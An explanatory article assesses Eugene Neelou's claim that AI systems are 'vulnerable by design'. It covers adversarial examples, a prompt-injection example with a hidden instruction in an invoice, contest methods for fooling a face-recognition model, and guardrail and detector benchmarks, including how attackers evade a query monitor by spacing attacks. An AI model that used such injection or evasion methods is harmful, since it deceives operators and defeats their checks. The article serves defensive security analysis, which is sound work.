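# Eugene Neelou on why AI systems can be attacked and how to secure them

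## Neelou's work and the claim that AI models are inherently open to attack

Eugene Neelou is a computer security specialist who works on attacks against AI systems and ways to stop them. His work draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of how someone can deliberately make a trained model fail. An attacker might alter a photograph so that a face-recognition system names the wrong person, or hide an instruction in an email that an AI assistant will read. Neelou has argued since at least 2021 that AI systems are inherently open to such attacks.

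Neelou was chief technology officer of Adversa AI, an Israeli company, when they spoke at two security events in 2021: the AI Village at DEF CON on 5 August and Hacktivity on 8 October. Adversa AI said both talks drew on Neelou's research into ten years of the field (*Adversa at DEFCON AI Village 2021*, 2021; *The History of Hacking AI Systems Talk at Hacktivity*, 2021). By September 2025 Neelou was Head of AI Security at Wallarm, a San Francisco company. Wallarm (2025) announced that Neelou was leading A2AS, a proposed security layer for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to do things like send email or change files. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) lists Neelou's affiliations as A2AS, Wallarm and OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security.

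Adversa AI now offers red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as a real adversary would) and software that blocks dangerous actions by coding agents. Its company page lists Alex Polyakov and Daniel Rubinstein as founders but not Neelou, whom Adversa AI (2022) called a co-founder. Wallarm sells protection for AI agents and for the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Both companies benefit when customers believe their AI systems are in danger. That does not make Neelou wrong, but it is a reason to check their claims against evidence from people who do not sell defenses.

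Neelou put the central claim most plainly in December 2022, on winning an award from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They said AI is "vulnerable by design" and about as secure as software was in the 1990s. The year before, in *The History of Adversarial AI*, Neelou and Polyakov had told a conference that AI applications "were never inherently robust". The comparison with the 1990s does not quite fit the phrase "by design". Software of that period was insecure largely because vendors gave security a low priority, and it became more secure when they gave it a higher one. Adversa AI's account of the DEF CON talk likewise blames hasty implementation. "Vulnerable by design" could therefore mean either that builders have left out protection or that adding it is impossible, and the second claim needs much stronger evidence.

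### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, on purpose, so that a model gives a wrong answer. The easiest place to see why such inputs exist is a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A positive total might mean "cat" and a negative total "not cat". An attacker who knows the weights raises every input with a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lowers every input with a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes then push the total in one direction, and the score moves by

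ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a model 10,000 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100, and an ε of 0.02 moves the score by 2. An image that scored −1 now scores +1, although no pixel has changed by more than a fiftieth of the scale. Random noise of the same strength barely moves the score because its effects mostly cancel out. With weights of equal size, it would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

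Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this explanation and extended it to neural networks. Their method calculates how the network's error would change with each pixel, then shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. They tested it on a standard set of handwritten digits, using an ε of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data, cut the error rate for that kind of network to 17.9%.

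The linear account is exact for linear models but only approximate for deep ones. It assumes that a network behaves linearly around any given input. Experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this assumption, because networks were less linear along the direction of attack than along a random direction. Rando, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Position* (2025) that the field still does not fully understand why these vulnerabilities exist.

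A language model reads its operator's instructions, the user's request and the results from its tools as a single body of text, the context window. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions somewhere in that text so that the model obeys the attacker instead of the operator. Neelou and their co-authors give the example of an assistant that processes invoices. An attacker hides a sentence in an invoice, telling the assistant to replace the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. The invoice enters the same context window as the operator's instructions, and no clear boundary separates the text the model should trust from the text it should only read. Unlike an adversarial example, a prompt injection does not require the attacker to do any arithmetic, know the model's weights or keep the change small, but both attacks arrive through the input that the system is designed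 to accept.

### What the 2021 survey counted

The evidence that Neelou presented in 2021 was mainly a count of research papers. Adversa AI's *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*, by Polyakov and Neelou, was published on 21 April 2021 and covers 1,932 papers posted between 2010 and 2019 on arXiv, an open repository that does not require peer review. Polyakov and Neelou included papers on attacks and defenses that assume a malicious actor. They excluded papers that used adversarial techniques for other purposes, such as explaining a model's decisions, as well as work on general reliability and most work on fairness. They dated each paper by its first submission. They give no search terms and do not explain how they checked their classification, so another team could not repeat the count exactly. Of the papers they counted, 1,619, or 84%, date from the last two years of the period, 2018 and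 2019.

Of these papers, 49.0% analyze attacks, 47.2% propose defenses, and the rest are literature reviews and software tools. Among attack cases, 81.0% are evasion, the survey's term for feeding an adversarial example to a working model. Poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data, comes next at 6.8%. Computer vision is the target in 65% of cases and language in 13%.

Alongside these figures, Polyakov and Neelou conclude that there are "dozens of effective attacks and almost no efficient defenses". The counts cannot support that, because researchers wrote nearly as many papers on defenses as on attacks. Paper counts also measure what interests researchers, as Polyakov and Neelou say they intended, whereas finding out whether a defense works requires attacking it.

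Other researchers had done that. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) cites studies from 2018 to 2020 that got past more than 50 defenses from leading machine-learning venues. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed them for the particular defense. The survey's main conclusion therefore seems to have been close to right, though the support for it comes from outside the survey.

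The conclusion says "almost" because adversarial training does help. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) measured how much in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, using a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A network with ordinary training classified 93.07% of the untouched photographs correctly, but only 2.25% under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 51.59% but lowered accuracy on untouched photographs by about ten points, to 82.60%. It is still a poor defense, because the network gets almost half the attacked images wrong.

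The survey is weaker on deployed systems. Polyakov and Neelou call the AI industry "terrifyingly unprepared for real-world attacks", and they list six incidents under the heading of AI security. Three involved no attacker: the retailer Target predicting customers' pregnancies, a Tesla failing to recognize a stopped van, and an LG robot freezing at a public demonstration. Neelou was more measured with the press, saying that attacks on AI systems were not yet prevalent but would become much more frequent, according to SoS-VO's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems*, a summary of an article in the trade publication Dark Reading.

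Help Net Security's *AI industry alarmingly unprepared for real-world attacks* included a stronger claim in its coverage of the survey. It listed as a key finding that each of the 60 machine-learning models most common in industry had at least one vulnerability. The wording comes from Adversa AI's press release, *Adversa releases Secure and Trusted AI report with exclusive retrospective, trends, predictions*, which has it in the highlights but not in Neelou's quotation. The survey contains no test of 60 models. The nearest figure is a count of more than 1,000 attack cases against "over 58 applications", where an application is a type of task, such as face recognition or malware detection. If the 60 came from that count, the claim is of very little use to a buyer, because the survey counted only tasks that somebody had published an attack on.

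### Intrinsic vulnerability and the guarantees that exist

Neelou returned to the question in 2025 in the A2AS paper, written with 17 co-authors. In Section 2.1, "Intrinsic Vulnerability", they attribute both adversarial examples and prompt injections to weaknesses intrinsic to current neural networks. Neelou and colleagues note that the first attacks on learning algorithms are more than twenty years old and that researchers have still found no "solutions with security guarantees" for adversarial examples. They blame the shared context window for prompt injection. They conclude that agents inherit a weakness to attacks that "cannot be fully eliminated by design".

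Their source for the missing guarantees is the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, which is too old to show what researchers had or had not found by 2025. It is also an odd source for the word "intrinsic", because Goodfellow and colleagues call the criticism of deep networks as vulnerable to attack "somewhat misguided". Unlike a linear model, a deep network can at least represent a function that resists small changes to its input, by keeping its answer constant around each training example while giving different answers to different examples. A theorem guarantees that a large enough network can represent such a function, but not that any training method will find it, and ordinary training does not optimize for one. On that view, the vulnerability comes at least partly from the training, which people can change.

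Guarantees of a limited kind arrived a few years later. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for a method that works with any existing classifier. The system makes many copies of an input and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, to every pixel of every copy. It classifies all the copies and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose that under this noise the leading class has a probability of at least p, and every other class a probability of at most q. Then no alteration shorter than

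R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the answer. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.9 becomes about 1.28 and 0.1 becomes about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Altering an image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but if the shift is small compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap. Among all classifiers that assign 90% of the original cloud to the leading class, the one that loses the most copies from that class divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Even this classifier still assigns about 75% of the copies to the leading class after a shift of 0.3, and it reaches 50% only at 0.64. The argument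 assumes nothing about the inside of the network, so it applies to very large ones. However, the system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee is extremely likely to hold but not certain. It also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct.

A radius of 0.64 allows only a small total change to an image. The attack on the linear model above changes each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02, so it has a length of 2, well outside the radius. In a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, even a change of one brightness step in every value has a length of about 1.5. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and chose the best noise level for each radius.

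| Radius | Correct, with a guarantee to that radius | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Section 2.1 is therefore wrong as written, since some defenses against adversarial examples do have guarantees. It would be more defensible to say that no known defense guarantees protection against the full range of changes an attacker can make, such as putting stickers on a road sign, without reducing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

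The case is stronger for prompt injection, where it is hard to define what a guarantee for the model would cover. An attack that alters a photograph of a cat is only of interest if the result still looks like a cat, so researchers have a reason to limit the size of the change. Text attacks on language models have no such natural limit. Rando and colleagues infer that there is "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations" for these models. This is a judgment about current prospects, not a proof of impossibility, and Neelou and colleagues do not cite such a proof either.

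### The objection that research assumes too strong an attacker

Some security researchers think the field has made its problem look harder than it is. A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want and what they can do. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the usual threat model in this research assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the AI model or unlimited attempts, and that the defender can't take ordinary security measures, such as watching for suspicious behavior. As a result, researchers take a defense seriously only if it is nearly perfect and built into the model.

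Their main example is a published attack on a system that flags improper access to hospital records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, is assumed to know 30% of a week's access log, or 24,749 requests. A physician who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) write that real attackers use simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not made adversarial defenses a priority. In a study of phishing pages that Eykholt and colleagues cite, the attackers relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling, and none used an attack from the research literature.

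Eykholt and colleagues also tested monitoring. Building an adversarial example usually takes a series of nearly identical queries, so their detector compared each new query with the previous 50. Without it, two standard attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded in all 100 trials. With it, one attack succeeded undetected in 7 trials and the other in 13. When the attackers inserted 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds, those counts rose to 25 and 23. With longer gaps, the attacks succeeded in nearly all trials, but they required many more queries and some guessing about how many past queries the detector stored.

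These results have limited reach. The experiment had a single user, and an attacker with many accounts would be harder to spot. An attacker can also prepare the image elsewhere and send it once, and Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model can stop that attack. It is realistic because adversarial examples often work across models. In the 2014 experiments, examples built against the adversarially trained network fooled the original one 40.9% of the time.

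The objection counts against the 2021 survey, in which four-fifths of the attack cases are evasion and most of the targets are vision systems. It is much weaker against Neelou's later concern with prompt injection. An attacker can inject a prompt by hiding a sentence in an invoice, which is the kind of simple tactic that real attackers prefer. This requires neither the model's weights nor a long series of queries.

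### Where robustness research stands in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial robustness, or how well a model keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it fail, has improved slowly. Rando and colleagues, who work at ETH Zurich and the AI company Anthropic, consider even the "toy" problem of small changes to images largely unsolved after a decade. They expect the problem to be harder for language models. A computer can search for the most damaging change to an image and finds better attacks than people do, but people still beat automated search at attacking language models. A defense that survives automated tests may therefore fail against a patient person. Researchers also struggle to agree on whether an attack has succeeded, because "harmful" output has no formal definition and they often leave the decision to another language model, which an attacker may also be able to fool.

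Outside checks may also become rarer. Other teams found many broken image defenses because they had the means to attack them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* predicts that this will not happen on the same scale for language models, since they are expensive to run and attacks on them are inefficient. If so, a language model defense may remain unbroken only because nobody has seriously tried to break it.

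*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) still described modern language models as vulnerable to "especially egregious" failures under attack, and named lowering attack success rates as the main challenge. It also called for clearer guidance on how to use evidence about robustness when deciding whether to accept a risk or add other protections. This is a more modest aim than guaranteeing robustness, and it leaves room for the system-level measures that Eykholt and colleagues favor.

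The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar view. When it announced its guidance in January 2024, it warned that no foolproof defense existed. Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the guidance, said that theoretical problems in securing AI algorithms "simply haven't been solved yet", and that anyone who said otherwise was selling "snake oil". This supports Neelou's view of current defenses, and NIST does not sell any itself. But Vassilev's "yet" leaves open a future solution, which "vulnerable by design" seems to rule out.

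The current edition of NIST's guidance, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), dates from March 2025. NIST planned to update it every year, but in May 2026 the OECD's catalogue entry, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), still pointed to that edition. The guidance covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive and generative systems, and misuse attacks on generative ones. It also describes the limits of some existing defenses. NIST and the A2AS paper agree closely about agents. In slides about the guidance, Vassilev describes agents as open to the same categories of attack as the generative models that plan and carry out their actions.

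## Testing AI systems by attacking them: the 2022 contest and the advice to NIST

In 2022 Neelou publicly tested the claim that AI is "vulnerable by design". They led the Adversa AI team that built the face-recognition track of the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC), which began at DEF CON's AI Village in 2019. Neelou also advised NIST in 2022 on its draft framework for managing AI risk and urged it to pay more attention to deliberate attacks.

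### The face-recognition contest

Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition* framed the task as a story about an internet company whose users log in with their faces instead of passwords. Contestants received photographs of ten celebrities. They had to alter each photograph in nine ways, so that the model mistook it for a different one of the other nine celebrities each time, for a total of 90 attacks. They had only black-box access, meaning they could send pictures to the model and read the scores it returned, but could not see its design, weights or training data. Adversa AI said it had hardened the model but did not explain how.

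The model returned two scores between 0 and 1. Confidence was the probability it gave to the target person, and stealthiness measured how closely the altered picture resembled the original. An attack succeeded if the model rated the target as the most likely person and stealthiness was at least 0.5. The ranking used total confidence, so contestants gained almost nothing by raising stealthiness above 0.5. These were the leading results in Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022), which gave no details for fifth place.

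| Place | Contestant | Main method | Confidence, out of 90 | Stealthiness, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Meinke | Pasted and blended faces, plus adversarial noise | 89.999912 | 54.27 |
| 2 | Zhe Zhao's team | Adversarial noise, developed on their own models | 89.999494 | 48.72 |
| 3 | Niklas Bunzel and Lukas Graner | Pasted faces | 89.998329 | 57.69 |
| 4 | Jérôme Rony | Adversarial noise alone | 89.984533 | 61.05 |
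| 6 | Ryan Reeves | Swapped and blended faces | 89.029803 | 52.79 |

In Dark Reading's *Adversarial AI Attacks Highlight Fundamental Security Issues*, Neelou described three ways to attack such a system: inserting a smaller image into the main one, blending two images, or adding noise calculated to make the model fail. The noise method produces an adversarial example and is usually the hardest for a person to notice. Citing Adversa AI's summary, the article reported that all but one contestant used the first two methods. The exception was Rony, who did not combine two images. Meinke and Zhao's team combined images but used noise as well.

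Adversa AI concluded that adversarial noise gave the best overall results, but the scores hardly support a ranking of methods. Less than 0.002 points out of 90 separated first place from third, and the third-placed team used no noise in its entry. That team, Bunzel and Graner, describe in *Face Pasting Attack* (2022) how they cut out the target's face, pasted it into the photograph and used a search program to adjust its position, size, angle and transparency. They needed about 7.7 queries on average for a successful attack and used 200 per attack for their final score. They also tried noise built on a substitute model, but it failed, with an average confidence of 0.0037.

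They also found a flaw in the contest. If they placed the target's face at the edge of the picture, with up to half of the face cropped off, the stealthiness score could approach 1.0 even though the picture looked clearly different from the original. They suspected that the measure considered only the area around the original face. Some of the winning pictures therefore contained a second, visible face that really was the target's. The login system in the story should still have refused such a picture, but poor input checks are as much a reason for that failure as what the network had learned.

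The contest was also easier for attackers than a real service might be. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022), an account by a co-organizer, says there was no limit on queries and reports 891,640 requests to the face-recognition track, with the winner making the most. A real login service could lock an account after a few failures and return only "yes" or "no", so an attacker would have no confidence score to guide the attack. A loose limit on attempts would not help much, though, against an attack that needs only eight.

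### What Neelou concluded from it

Neelou told Dark Reading that AI makes systems easier to attack because it enlarges the attack surface, the points at which someone can try to break in. The contest could not show this because it did not compare a system with AI to one without. The claim is still sound when a company adds a model to an application and changes nothing else, because the model brings new inputs and training data to protect. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US research nonprofit MITRE, also treats AI as an addition to the attack surface. When AI replaces part of a system, the effect on security depends on what it replaces. For example, a face login may be less secure than a cryptographic key but more secure than a password that users share.

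Their other conclusion was that "traditional cybersecurity cannot protect from AI vulnerabilities". This is true of a product such as a firewall, which cannot recognize a manipulated face, but it is too strong a claim about whole systems. In the same article, Adam Gleave recommended ordinary security measures for AI, which were limiting queries, restricting access and having a person approve the AI's decisions. Gleave was then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley and had helped to beat a professional-level Go program with moves no sensible player would make. He agreed with Neelou about the models themselves, and said he would assume by default that any machine-learning system is insecure.

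Neelou's own advice was broader than the quotation. In *Introducing MLSecOps*, slides for a December talk, Neelou (2022) repeated that traditional solutions "don't help" but told developers to secure the entire AI system as well as the model. The recommended controls included secure coding, secure communications and activity monitoring, all familiar to security teams.

One successful contest can show that a particular model fails and how easily, but not how often other face-recognition systems fail, or that fraud detection and medical systems "can be bypassed in a similar way", as Neelou said. Neelou told contestants that Adversa AI's team had never seen a face-recognition system without a vulnerability, but didn't say how many systems the team had tested. They also said they had designed the contest to raise awareness, and it was better suited to that than to measurement. The design of a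 2025 contest could reveal more. Some entrants built detectors of manipulated images and others built models meant to stay accurate under attack, according to Biometric Update's *IJCB's facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off*.

### The advice to NIST

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Organizations use "map" to describe a system and its risks, "measure" to assess those risks and "manage" to act on them. NIST took comments on the second draft until 29 September 2022, according to the notice that Avanade (2022) reproduced in its submission.

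Neelou, in *Adversa AI expert feedback for the NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft*, made three requests:

- MAP 1, which covers a system's context, should list threat modeling as a separate item. The draft dealt mostly with intended uses and unintended risks, and barely mentioned people who want to compromise a system.
- MEASURE 2.7, on security and resilience, should call for adversarial testing based on a threat model. The testers should be experts in both machine learning and the exploitation of vulnerabilities.
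- MANAGE should connect to NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, so that AI security has a lifecycle of its own.

The first request, for threat modeling, is the most persuasive, because a team that considers only accidents may test a face login in poor light and never try a photograph with two faces. Threat modeling also helps an organization decide which attacks not to defend against, and Neelou acknowledged that protecting a system from every possible attack is not always feasible.

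Neelou recommended Adversa AI's "Top Ten" attacks as a minimum set that every test should cover. The shares below come from the 2021 survey by Polyakov and Neelou.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Share of attack cases in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to change the model's decision | 81.0% |
| Poisoning | Corrupts training data to make decisions unreliable | 6.8% |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a record was in the training data | 3.5% |
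| Backdooring | Uses training data to plant behavior that a secret trigger sets off | 2.3% |
| Model extraction | Queries a model to learn its internal details | 1.9% |
| Attribute inference | Works out secret details of data from public information | 1.3% |
| Trojaning | Tampers with a model, or distributes a tampered one | 1.2% |
| Model inversion | Recovers secret inputs from public outputs | 1.2% |
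| Resource exhaustion | Overworks a system until it slows down or stops | Not in the 2021 list |
| Reprogramming | Makes a model perform a different task | 0.2% |

A list like this stops a tester from trying only evasion and overlooking the theft of training data. The submission calls it an "unbiased and science-based list of the most important attacks", which is less convincing. Adversa AI's 2021 survey ranked attacks by the number of papers about them, not by the harm they did. The survey's ten shares add up to 100%, so its list seems to contain every type counted rather than a selection. Attacks on watermarks came ninth, at 0.6%. Neelou told NIST that the submitted list was based on 5,000 papers, far more than the survey covered, but gave no new shares. The submitted list has no entry for prompt injection, which became Neelou's main concern three years later.

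The lifecycle that Neelou offered NIST as a sample also goes back to the 2021 survey, where Polyakov and Neelou adapted it from the Cybersecurity Framework and a model by the research firm Gartner. It has four stages:

1. Identify: list all models, datasets and suppliers, work out the threats and rank the weaknesses.
2. Protect: train staff, harden the models and build security into development.
3. Detect: monitor the running system, block attacks and test the defenses with red-team exercises.
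4. Respond: investigate incidents, contain them and improve the controls.

The results of the last stage feed back into the first. The Cybersecurity Framework also had a "recover" function, which Polyakov and Neelou did not include as a separate stage. That is a gap, because a company with a poisoned model has to restore an earlier version or retrain it.

NIST published the final framework on 26 January 2023, according to AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. It did not make threat modeling a separate item under MAP 1. MEASURE 2.7, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MEASURE-2.7*, only calls for organizations to evaluate and document security and resilience. It does not specify adversarial testing or the testers' expertise, although NIST's companion Playbook suggests red-team exercises. Neelou's slides describe them as a contributor to the framework, which is fair because they submitted comments,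 but there is no sign that NIST adopted their wording. UC Berkeley commenters had made a similar request, asking NIST to cover misuse more clearly in MAP and possibly in MEASURE 2.7.

NIST later moved closer to Neelou's position in separate documents. The 2025 guidance by Vassilev and colleagues gives organizations a public catalogue of attacks and mitigations, so they no longer need a vendor's list. NIST also released a first draft of a Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. According to the unofficial *NIST AI RMF implementation guide* on uinat.pages.dev, the profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework's functions to AI, including recovery, which is close to Neelou's third request. Vendors were still pressing NIST on testing in April 2026, when *CLS Labs Contributes to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Arbour, 2026) described proposals for additional actions under MEASURE 2.7.

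### Why test results expire

A test result applies to the system on the day of the test. The developer may later retrain the model, change its instructions or connect a new tool, and attackers may invent a new method. In MLSEC's phishing track, for example, contestants in 2021 could disguise a malicious web page by encoding its contents. For 2022, CUJO AI trained some of its models on the decoded page, which stopped that trick, but contestants found other ways to evade detection.

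Adversa AI's product page *Break your AI before attackers do* goes further and calls continuous red teaming and remediation "the only viable way" to protect agents. The closest phrase in Neelou's own slides is "automated and repeated validation", and the lifecycle he wrote with Polyakov calls for regular penetration testing. Neither implies that testing is the only protection.

People at Microsoft, which helped organize MLSEC, also favor repeated testing. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of its AI Red Team described the work as a "continuous game of cat and mouse" in the Berkman Klein Center's *An Inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* (2025). His colleague Pete Bryan told CSO that because AI systems are probabilistic, a tester has to repeat a test under varying conditions even when nobody has changed the system.

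Repetition cannot prove that a system is safe, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a tester makes 1,000 random, independent attempts and none succeeds. The highest success rate r that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives r ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. Now suppose the true rate is 0.1%. The tester had a 37% chance of seeing no successes at all. An attacker who makes 5,000 independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

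1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993,

or 99.3%. To be 95% confident that such an attacker has less than a 1% chance, the tester would need about 1.5 million attempts without a single success.

Real attackers do better than random trials would suggest because they adapt. Bunzel and Graner used each score to choose their next attempt, and an attacker who finds one input that works can often reuse it. A low failure rate on random trials is therefore weak evidence of how long a skilled attacker would need to succeed. Red teaming is good at finding weaknesses to fix, and repeating it catches those introduced by later changes, but it doesn't measure how many remain undiscovered.

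### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not try to make their models robust. Raff and Farris worked at Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, so they too had a commercial interest in how companies handle AI risk. Their argument starts with cost. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model makes only its usual errors. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

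z < A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a company can accept losing only 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to make the model robust. Training a robust model can also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

The adversarially trained network that Eykholt and colleagues measured would make fewer errors than the ordinary one only if attacks made up more than about 17.5% of inputs. But errors rarely do equal harm. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the adversarially trained network is the better choice if a successful attack does more than about 210 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That is possible at a bank, where a fraudster may move the money out of reach, but unlikely in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

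Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures. A company can require users to register, add human-written rules, and check a random sample of the model's decisions to estimate how common attacks are. It can also retrain the model every few months. Retraining makes old test results unreliable, but it can also stop attacks built against the old model from working.

Their best example is a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to validate invoices. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to impersonate people and obtained $77 million. A more robust face model might have helped, but if the office had registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys, it would not have had to depend on faces. The case supports Neelou's warning about the attack surface and contradicts the remark that traditional cybersecurity cannot protect against AI vulnerabilities.

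Raff and colleagues take attacks like those in the contest seriously. They rate black-box evasion as realistic, and they recommend robust models for some governments, banks and suppliers whose models other companies build on. They also expect attacks on the model to become the easiest option left as companies close off other routes. They advise organizations at high risk to start by cataloguing plausible attacks on each model, which is essentially the threat modeling that Neelou wanted in MAP 1.

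Their cost model covers systems that classify inputs, and some of the remedies work less well for AI agents. Registering users, for example, does not stop an assistant from following an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice.

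## Why Neelou considers guardrails and filters insufficient

To catch attacks such as instructions hidden in invoices, a company can buy a guardrail, which is a filter or second model that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI system. In Help Net Security's *A2AS framework targets prompt injection and agentic AI security risks*, Neelou said that these products "miss prompt injections, add significant latency, or block safe behaviors". Neelou added, without giving figures, that many companies "choose to do nothing" because no universal, reliable and scalable technology exists.

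The fuller argument, which Neelou shares with their co-authors, is in Sections 2.2 and 2.3 of the A2AS paper.

| Defense | How it works | Fault that Neelou and colleagues find |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Rules block inputs that contain known malicious phrases | Misses advanced or new attacks |
| Detection model | A separate model classifies each input as safe or malicious | New attacks get past it, and it adds delay |
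| Security instructions in the prompt | Text in the context window tells the model how to treat outside content | Relies on the model's own reasoning, so protection varies between models |
| Isolation by design | The application keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans actions | "Theoretically robust", but too complex for many deployments |
| Security training | The developer trains the model to ignore injected instructions | Expensive, needs repeating, and no help to companies that use someone else's model |

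Neelou and colleagues conclude that the first four lack security guarantees, which leaves companies to manage "unavoidable tradeoffs". They cite a single study for each criticism in Section 2.2.

### Filters and detection models

Pattern matching is the weakest of these defenses. A rule catches only the wordings that someone has listed, and it blocks innocent emails that quote them. Detection models learn from examples and can recognize new wordings, but attackers have evaded them too. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, cites research in which defenses that had held against fixed sets of attacks failed once attackers adapted.

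Neelou and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, to show that no existing product works against every kind of attack. The comparison mainly concerns jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce harmful content that it would normally refuse. Wang and colleagues tested 13 guardrail set-ups on a small open model against nine kinds of jailbreak. On average, the attacks succeeded 23.7% of the time without a guardrail and 13.5% with the best one. With one guardrail, they succeeded more often than with none, at 30.3%. The strongest attack, which adapts over several messages, succeeded at least 85% of the time against 12 of the 13 set-ups.

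This supports the criticism, but it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection. Wang and colleagues also tested the guardrails built on language models with 203 injection samples and called their ability to catch them "modest at best".

The evidence that guardrails cause too much delay is weaker. Neelou and colleagues cite *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that detection models often add "significant or even prohibitive latency". In that study, small classifiers took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per check. General-purpose language models acting as judges took 0.4 to 8.9 seconds, and were slowest when they reasoned step by step. If an agent checks 20 tool results one after another, a 0.05-second classifier adds one second, while an 8.6-second judge adds nearly three minutes. Long delays are therefore a problem with only some guardrails. A newer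 guard model, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), had a median delay of 0.014 seconds in its makers' own benchmark and caught 88% of English prompt injections.

Kumar and colleagues also found that products trade security against usefulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.000 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but 0.010 on one set of harmful requests. The study comes from Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products tested. Enkrypt's service scored at least 0.84 on every set with a delay of about 0.05 seconds, but this result would be more convincing from an outside tester.

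Liu's test, published in October 2026, is closer to the problem of securing an agent. Liu ran 15 detectors on three benchmarks. For AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (customer service), which are simulated, the detectors checked tool results. The third, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and code with inserted attacks. For each benchmark, Liu set every detector to flag 1% of safe inputs and counted the attacks it caught. These are five of the results.

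| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. A buyer who looked only at its BIPIA results would choose a detector that misses almost every attack in AgentDojo. At its default setting, PIGuard also flagged a tool's harmless message that a password had been updated, and it would have stopped 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks in which nothing malicious happened.

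Neelou's complaint is fair for many of these products but not the best ones. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the safe AgentDojo outputs at its default setting and 0.7% of those from τ-bench. However, all of Liu's attacks were fixed in advance, so the detection rates are upper limits on what a company could expect against an attacker who adapts.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

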